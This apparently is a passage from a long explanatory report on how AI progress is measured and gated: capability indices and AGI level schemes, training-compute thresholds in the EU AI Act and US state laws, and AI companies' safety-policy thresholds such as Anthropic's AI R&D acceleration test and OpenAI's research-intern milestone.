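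The index has shown no sign of another large acceleration since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year.

### Why no point on the scale marks AGI

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls ECI values "meaningless by themselves". The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and it has no maximum. A forecaster can use the index to judge whether progress is speeding up, but not to predict whether AGI will arrive at a score of 180 or 250.

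A forecaster can convert index points into a more concrete measure, such as METR's time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of that horizon. Going from a 16-hour horizon to one month of work takes 3.4 doublings, or about 17 points at that rate. But the forecaster still has to guess which horizon is long enough, and the conversion may no longer hold.

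Another way is to mark human performance on the scale. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this but describes putting people and AI on one axis as "arguably quite objectionable". Some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, while others are the reverse, so no single difficulty value can be right for both. A person's place on the scale would then depend on which tests the analyst included. The post therefore tries four skills instead of one.

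Epoch refits the whole ECI whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone testing it again. Epoch may also revisit the values it assigned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anyone who sets a fixed gate at 170 therefore needs to name the edition of the index.

A single number also hides uneven abilities. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares the overall index with versions for particular subjects:

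| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not stated | 167 |

A score of 170 in mathematics means that Astra does as well on mathematics tests as you would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Astra leads overall, but the last column, where Fable 5.1 is ahead, is more relevant to forecasting when AI will replace programmers.

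Ho and colleagues found the same kind of unevenness between companies. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, overall ability alone explained about 71% of the variation on average, which is impressive for such a simple statistical model but still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

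Combined benchmarks are also subject to Goodhart's law, since a company can train its models to do well on several of the included tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Level schemes do what the ECI can't, which is to name stages and say where they begin. The best known is *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first released in 2023. They separate *performance*, how well a system does compared with people, from *generality*, how wide a range of tasks it can do. For general systems, the levels are:

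| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues chose the percentile thresholds themselves. The thresholds are easy to understand, but there is no evidence that AI's move from the 89th percentile to the 90th has any particular effect on society. The paper placed the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, at the Emerging level. It did not supply a benchmark, so a company and its critics could use the scheme to put the same model at different levels.

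Taken literally, the word "most" would also allow a system to count as a Virtuoso AGI if it performed at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and was hopeless at the other 40. That could be a false pass if the other 40 include remembering events from the previous week.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" to mean the Competent level. They treat intelligence as a continuum and decline to set a precise cut-off for AGI, arguing that discussing what comes after it doesn't require one. Two of them, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, helped write the original scheme.

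The definition of superintelligence is more specific. At a minimum, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The technology is limited because people with better tools can do more, and people who were allowed to build a superintelligence first could match it at anything. Nobody could run this comparison, so the definition can't serve as a gate.

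### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, rates AI systems with a percentage score instead of a level. A score of 100% means matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed.

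The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to go together in people. This is a better basis than round percentiles, but an AI's strengths need not group in the same way. The equal weights are also a choice, since nothing in the theory shows that hearing matters as much as reasoning.

Hendrycks and his co-authors gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The full marks for mathematics are compatible with the 13% that the stronger GPT-5 Pro scored on FrontierMath Tier 4, because the first test compares AI with an educated adult and the second with a research mathematician.

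The two totals don't give a reliable date for reaching 100%. They are 30 points apart and the models came out 29 months apart, so a straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2029. But each ability can earn at most 10 points, and GPT-5 already had all 10 in mathematics. Further progress has to come from the weak areas, which may improve much faster or slower than the strong ones did.

A total score can also hide a disabling weakness. A system unable to remember anything new could still score 90%, even though it would perform poorly as an employee.

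### The Kardashev-style scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, borrows the idea for a scale that runs from AAI-0, software that follows a fixed script, to AAI-4, full AGI. He complains that most such scales only describe their levels, so he attaches numerical thresholds to each of his.

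The thresholds apply to ten measures, including autonomy, planning, memory, physical embodiment and economic output. Each raw result, r, becomes a number between 0 and 1:

measure = (r − L) / (U − L),

where L is a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned language model, and U is a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. Results below L count as 0 and those above U as 1.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. If a system's raw result is 60 and the target is 100, a baseline of 20 gives a score of 0.5. If the baseline rises to 50 because ordinary models have improved, the same result gives a score of 0.2. A forecaster would have to freeze the baseline for the gate to keep marking the same level of capability.

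Chojecki combines the ten measures with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises lopsided systems more than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, a system with 0.8 on nine measures and 0.1 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.73 and a geometric mean of 0.65. This penalty is fairly mild for a system that is nearly useless on one measure, so Chojecki also wants minimum scores for memory, accurate recall and reasoning before a system can move up a level.

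The most original part of the scale is its test of self-improvement, in which Chojecki compares a system with a frozen copy of itself. Suppose the system's score rises from 0.60 to 0.72 after it revises its own methods, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.60 to 0.65 because the test conditions got easier. The system gets credit only for the difference, 0.07. Higher levels also require evidence that a system can maintain its performance when websites and tools change, and can expand what it does without help.

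Chojecki set the thresholds alone. His placements of present-day systems are illustrations based on synthetic experiments, not measurements of real models. He also proves that an AAI-3 agent eventually becomes superintelligent if it meets certain conditions, notably that it keeps improving fast enough. The dispute is over whether real systems would meet those conditions.

### Requiring several tests at once

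The forecasting site Metaculus avoids averages altogether. Its question on "weakly general AI" asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test hard enough for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to;
- beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams;
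- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play.

The question uses tests that existed when it was written and that cover quite different skills. It also requires a unified system that can, for example, explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game, so a company can't pass by putting four separate programs behind one menu. Pooling results across systems makes AI look more general than any one system is, as when Epoch counts a FrontierMath problem as solved if any model has ever solved it.

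A joint condition like this reduces false passes. Take the earlier example, in which a stage has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and systems pass a test in 90% of the cases where it is near and 60% of the others. With four independent tests of this kind, 100 cases work out as follows:

| | One test | All four tests | Any three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 48 | 10 | 38 |
| False fails | 2 | 7 | 1 |
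| Probability of the stage after a pass | 27% | 56% | 33% |
| Probability of the stage after a fail | 6% | 9% | 2% |

Requiring all four tests cuts false passes by almost four fifths but more than triples false fails. A pass becomes much stronger evidence, but a fail becomes weaker because there are more ways to fail. These benefits shrink when the tests aren't independent. If a system that passes one test always passes the others, four tests are no better than one. This is a good reason to combine a conversation, an exam and a video game instead of three exams.

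A gate with several conditions opens only when AI meets the last one. If AI meets three of the conditions in 2023 and the fourth in 2028, the gate opens in 2028, even if the fourth has little to do with the stage the forecaster cares about. A condition may also have no result because nobody ran the test. The Loebner contest ended before ChatGPT appeared, and AI companies have little commercial reason to spend 100 hours on an Atari game from 1984.

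Requiring a pass on any three of the four tests would help with both problems. In the example, this rule produces fewer false passes and fewer false fails than a single test, although passing three is much less convincing than passing all four. It also prevents one obsolete or neglected test from keeping the gate closed.

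## Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to single out the most advanced AI models. When training a model takes more than a set number of FLOP, its developer takes on legal duties. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in American laws.

### How the EU threshold works

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally belongs to the lower tier if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers this amount of compute typical for training a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for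 Llama 3.

This lower threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Developers in this tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The upper tier is for models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is therefore a proxy for how close a model is to the frontier, which changes as new models are released.

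A developer in the upper tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over about 68 days, would cross the threshold on about the 18th day. But the developer would know the planned total before training began, so the two weeks would normally start earlier. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, and ask for clearer rules on how certain developers must be that a run will exceed the threshold.

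A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. The developer has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and numbers of users. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members, who advise on classification and other matters. A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait six months and give new reasons.

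Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Fines for developers of the most powerful models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

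### What the EU counts

The EU counts the computation used to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Its guidelines describe two ways to estimate this computation, from chip time or from the model's design. Outsiders use the same two methods.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that later developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, or about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The argument that fine-tuning adds little is weaker now that reasoning training can take a fifth as much compute as pre-training, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

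Even the EU's broader count can leave out most of the compute behind a distilled model. Suppose a teacher model, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, uses 400 billion parameters per token and writes a trillion tokens of training text. Generating that text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A student with 40 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text, which takes another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, because the count excludes the teacher's training.

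A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission generally presumes a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company may then become the provider of a new model, with its own duties. Otherwise, the Commission judges case by case.

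One third is a high threshold. OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute to turn it into the much stronger o1-high, and a company that did the same to another developer's open model would stay well under a third. The allowance also grows with the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26, so another company could modify it using ten times the compute of the systemic-risk threshold without triggering the presumption.

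### The American laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they secured the models' parameters, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, because a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

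States have kept the main figure but added conditions about money.

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Money condition | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
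| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 also treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this limit doesn't rise with the size of the original model.

Under SB 53, every developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, had a cost condition, as SB 1047 did, and also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final version uses California's revenue figure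 instead.

Cost and revenue conditions exclude different developers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. If computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, the cost falls below $100 million after about 15 months, after which the cost condition excludes some models that exceed the compute threshold. A revenue condition is easier for outsiders to check, but it may exempt a start-up that has raised billions from investors but hasn't sold anything. Such a company could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework in California.

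### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet. Cloud companies can help verify the figure without seeing the model's design, and a developer can't easily manipulate it.

More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. At the same chip price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which few university departments could pay.

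Heim and Koessler would use evaluation results, not compute, to determine the final safeguards. They accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They think the EU and the 2023 US executive order mostly followed this approach.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gets a legal status with continuing duties, which its developer can avoid only by arguing for an exception. Evaluation is one of those duties, and a reassuring result doesn't automatically end the others. A threshold with these consequences needs to be more accurate than one that only requires developers to notify a regulator.

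### The case against

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of a compute threshold, which is to filter for models worth examining. Their reply holds if the filter rarely misses a dangerous model, but training methods have improved since they wrote, making that less certain.

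Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI made this case together. They argue that how much a FLOP improves a model now depends on how the developer uses it, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability, and no single threshold can account for that. If pre-training had only become more efficient, in their view, lawmakers could correct for it by updating the threshold from time to time. Google is subject to the EU rules, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the evidence from reasoning models supports the argument.

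Even so, these writers accept compute for choosing which models to scrutinise, because they expect the developers that spend the most on compute to keep producing the models with the most advanced abilities. Their position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than to Hooker's.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object to compute thresholds on legal grounds. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, both of which supported the project. Technological neutrality is the principle that a law shouldn't favour one technical design over another. A compute threshold favours some designs because it puts more duties on a developer that trains one large model than on one that gets similar results by distilling or fine-tuning. Meyers and colleagues also doubt that high compute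 is sufficient, or even necessary, for high risk, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute.

They also point out that developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty comparable to the upper tier's duties to monitor a model after release and report serious incidents. If a distilled model falls below the threshold and then causes serious harm, its developer may not have to tell the AI Office. A false fail could therefore also leave the regulator without evidence that the gate had missed a model.

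### How a fixed line erodes

Suppose that in 2023 it took 10^25 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous ability. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the requirement after t years is

10^25 ÷ g^t.

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute required after three years is 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it improves sixfold a year, the requirement is 10^25 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. At the same chip price, the first run would cost about $500,000 and the second about $65,000, so a university department could afford either.

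Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that efficiency gains are smaller at low compute budgets, in which case the compute requirement would fall more slowly. The danger also depends on people's defences, which may be better by the time thousands of organisations can train such a model.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing. GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators agreed on the Act in late 2023, was trained with about twice the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and very few other models exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. Epoch projected that about 10 models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

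Training Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 50 times the EU threshold. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a developer can be

log(50) ÷ log(5) ≈ 2.4 years

behind the largest run and still be above the line. Three years after Grok 4, this lag would be 5.4 years. By then the presumption that such a model matches the most advanced ones would be plainly false.

These false passes take up regulators' time. The EU unit that supervises the most advanced models has 37 officials, according to tportal, citing Politico. With 100 models above the threshold, each official would have nearly three to supervise, and time spent on the many that need less attention would leave less for those that need it most.

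So the EU threshold is becoming too high for catching a fixed ability and too low for identifying the frontier. Moving it improves one at the expense of the other:

| Aim after three years | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Catch the same ability, with efficiency growing sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Catch the same ability, with efficiency growing threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Keep up with the largest runs, growing fivefold a year | 1.25 × 10^27 |

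The last figure is more than 3,000 times the one above it and more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. A regulator that raised its threshold mechanically with the growth trend from 2023 would therefore have a threshold above every training run with a public estimate.

### The dispute over 10^25

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary by *delegated act*, a measure it can adopt without repeating the full legislative process. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, which brings smaller companies above the threshold. Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to raise it.

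The EU faced political pressure in 2025 to raise its compute threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported both a revised threshold and a mechanism for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

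It had still not committed to a change seven months after that date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months. A change would make planning harder for companies, which need to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend months training it.

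The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments didn't suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Enforcement of those duties began a few days later, and the Commission appears not to have changed the 10^25 compute threshold since.

Raising the threshold to the American level of 10^26 would shorten the list but could remove models that matter. Epoch AI's estimates put both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 below that level, even though GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world at its release. These estimates are imprecise.

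### Possible repairs

A *moving threshold* could be tied to the size of the largest training run. If it were set at a tenth of that run, the threshold based on Grok 4 would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On Epoch's estimates, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would then leave the upper tier, while GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would stay in it. GPT-5 could fall on either side. One very large run would also raise the threshold for every other developer without making their models safer. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews with advice from expert groups. These reviews are slower than a formula but can account for changes in training methods.

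A threshold based on *rank* would cover a fixed number of models, such as the 15 with the most training compute. This would suit a regulator with 37 officials, but a developer could not tell in advance whether its model would be covered, because that depends on its rivals' secret plans. The law would also leave out dangerous models. If 40 models could help someone build a biological weapon, at least 25 of them would not be covered. Ranking models by ability would better fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but a developer would not learn its model's rank until after training.

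Under a *company-level test*, the law applies to any developer whose total spending or research compute exceeds some amount. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind suggest regulating organisations as one alternative, partly because it avoids arguments over which FLOP to count. Final training runs can be a small part of a company's research and development compute, so a company-level test would reflect much more of its work. It could also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases. Its weakness is that it can miss a small company that distils or fine-tunes someone else's powerful model. Revenue is a particularly poor test because it measures sales rather than research.

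*Ability tests* are the most direct fix. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. But ability tests come after training, and a developer may have reasons to make its model score badly on them. The choice of harness can also determine the result, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, so a law would have to specify the harness.

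The EU could combine compute and test gates without first deciding whether 10^25 is too high or too low. It could keep that figure as the threshold for notification and testing, and let models leave the upper tier routinely, rather than exceptionally, if tests show they are well behind the frontier. This would deal with most of the false passes. The Commission would still have to use its designation power to catch dangerous models below the threshold, and it could do so only after someone noticed them.

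## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies also set gates for themselves. In a typical safety policy, a company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. In the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a rise in effective compute triggered the tests, and the test results triggered the safeguards.

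### Testing after each jump in effective compute

In 2023 OpenAI promised to evaluate its leading models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). According to a forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI would fine-tune the model to bring out its dangerous abilities, test it with and without its safeguards, and score the risk. Those scores would determine whether the company could release the model or keep developing it.

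Anthropic's multiple was four and Google DeepMind's was six. Both also planned to test about every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. The table converts the multiples into time, assuming effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The last column shows the number of tests in a training run that ends with 16 times the effective compute of the company's previous model.

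| Company | Increase that triggers tests | Time between tests | Tests during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 3.5 months | 4 |
| Anthropic | 4× | 7 months | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | 9 months | 1 |

A model can improve a lot between two tests, so Google DeepMind planned "early warning" tests that a model would pass some way before it became dangerous.

This trigger is hard to apply because effective compute includes gains from better methods, which a company can't measure from how much computation its chips perform. For example, the reasoning training that probably turned GPT-4o into o1-high added little compute but a lot of ability. To express that gain as effective compute, OpenAI would have had to test the model first and then work out how much ordinary training would bring the same improvement.

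Later policies rely more on abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 added a quick preliminary check on whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment, and kept the fourfold increase as one reason to run one. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published Risk Reports, which it aims to have outsiders review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement abilities. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties, that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the compute thresholds in law. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company has added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" so that it starts assessing and reducing a risk before a model reaches a critical level.

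The change probably came because companies now improve their models often, sometimes with little extra training compute. Anthropic published assessments of Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. All three models could have been released between two tests seven months apart. But a compute trigger could prompt a test during training, whereas an assessment published with a release comes afterwards.

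### What a twofold acceleration means

The companies have separate thresholds for AI research because an AI that speeds up this research leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. An AI reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

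Anthropic's threshold uses a lower speed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

Each part of that phrase needs evidence. The pace of development is how much Anthropic's models improve per year, which the company measures with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. "Twofold" means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. A single good model that arrives early would not count as "sustained".

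The choice of baseline can change how much AI progress appears to have accelerated. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, and put two years of such progress at roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic instead uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

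"AI-attributable" is the hardest part of the threshold to assess, because AI companies are also hiring people and buying chips. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as before. If extra staff alone would have made progress 1.15 times as fast and extra chips alone 1.25 times, together they account for a factor of about 1.44. That leaves a factor of 2 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 1.39 attributable to AI, so the company is well short of the threshold even though its rate of progress has doubled.

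A company knows how many people and chips it has added, but it has to estimate what they would have achieved without AI. At Anthropic, METR could set aside faster growth in training compute, but the chips used for experiments remain a possible factor. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but the company cautions in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its available compute had also grown a lot.

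Staff estimates are weaker evidence. The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR considered the figure very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The cleanest method would be an experiment that allows AI on randomly chosen tasks, though METR's own experiment with programmers probably understated the gain because of who took part.

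### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

Anthropic wrote in September that external testing was consistent with its finding on Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had tested the model for ten business days on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research and whether Opus 5.5 would do so now, but it did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

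Six weeks later, METR published its much longer assessment, estimating a 1.9-fold acceleration. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October.

thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Whether she is right depends partly on the meaning of "AI-attributable 2×". If it means that progress has doubled and AI is the main cause, 1.9 is about as close to 2 as anyone could measure. If it means that AI alone must double progress, the relevant figure is about 1.7, because METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. At that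 share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times its old rate to meet the threshold.

METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so if the 80% is right, AI's part could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4. On these figures, Anthropic can truthfully report that its measures do not show a twofold effect, but they don't rule one out either.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He promised a report assessing the company against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

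### Why AI can do more of the work without doubling the pace

Five days before publishing the Opus 5.5 assessment, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction under human supervision. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

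Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, while the policy threshold concerns how fast the models improve.

A standard formula called Amdahl's law shows how the two can diverge. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

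1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s at 26%, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35, even if AI finishes its share instantly. To reach a factor of two, AI must also speed up the work that people still lead. The next table assumes that AI does the 26% ten times as fast and that 10% of the work gets no faster.

| Speed-up in the 64% where AI collaborates | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3× |
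| 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 2× | 2.2× |

Even 2.2 would overstate the speed-up if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. If training runs and experiments that AI can't shorten take half the calendar time, the overall speed-up falls to about 1.4. Anthropic has seen this effect in human code review, which became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

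AI's share can also rise because AI does things nobody would have paid a person to do, such as running a hundred minor checks overnight. That may be useful, but it saves no human time.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. He gave March 2028 as the date for "a legitimate AI researcher". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

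OpenAI counts a system as a research intern if it can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Much of its published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher by AI agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

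The success data are closer to the definition. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The definition permits human direction, so these interventions are consistent with it. However, those tasks take a person a day at most, and the definition includes tasks of a few days.

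The milestone is a gate in that OpenAI declared a new stage when its measurements reached it. But it is a product goal, and reaching it does not trigger any safeguards.

### When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's policy did lead to restrictions in cybersecurity. Under its 2025 framework, a model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

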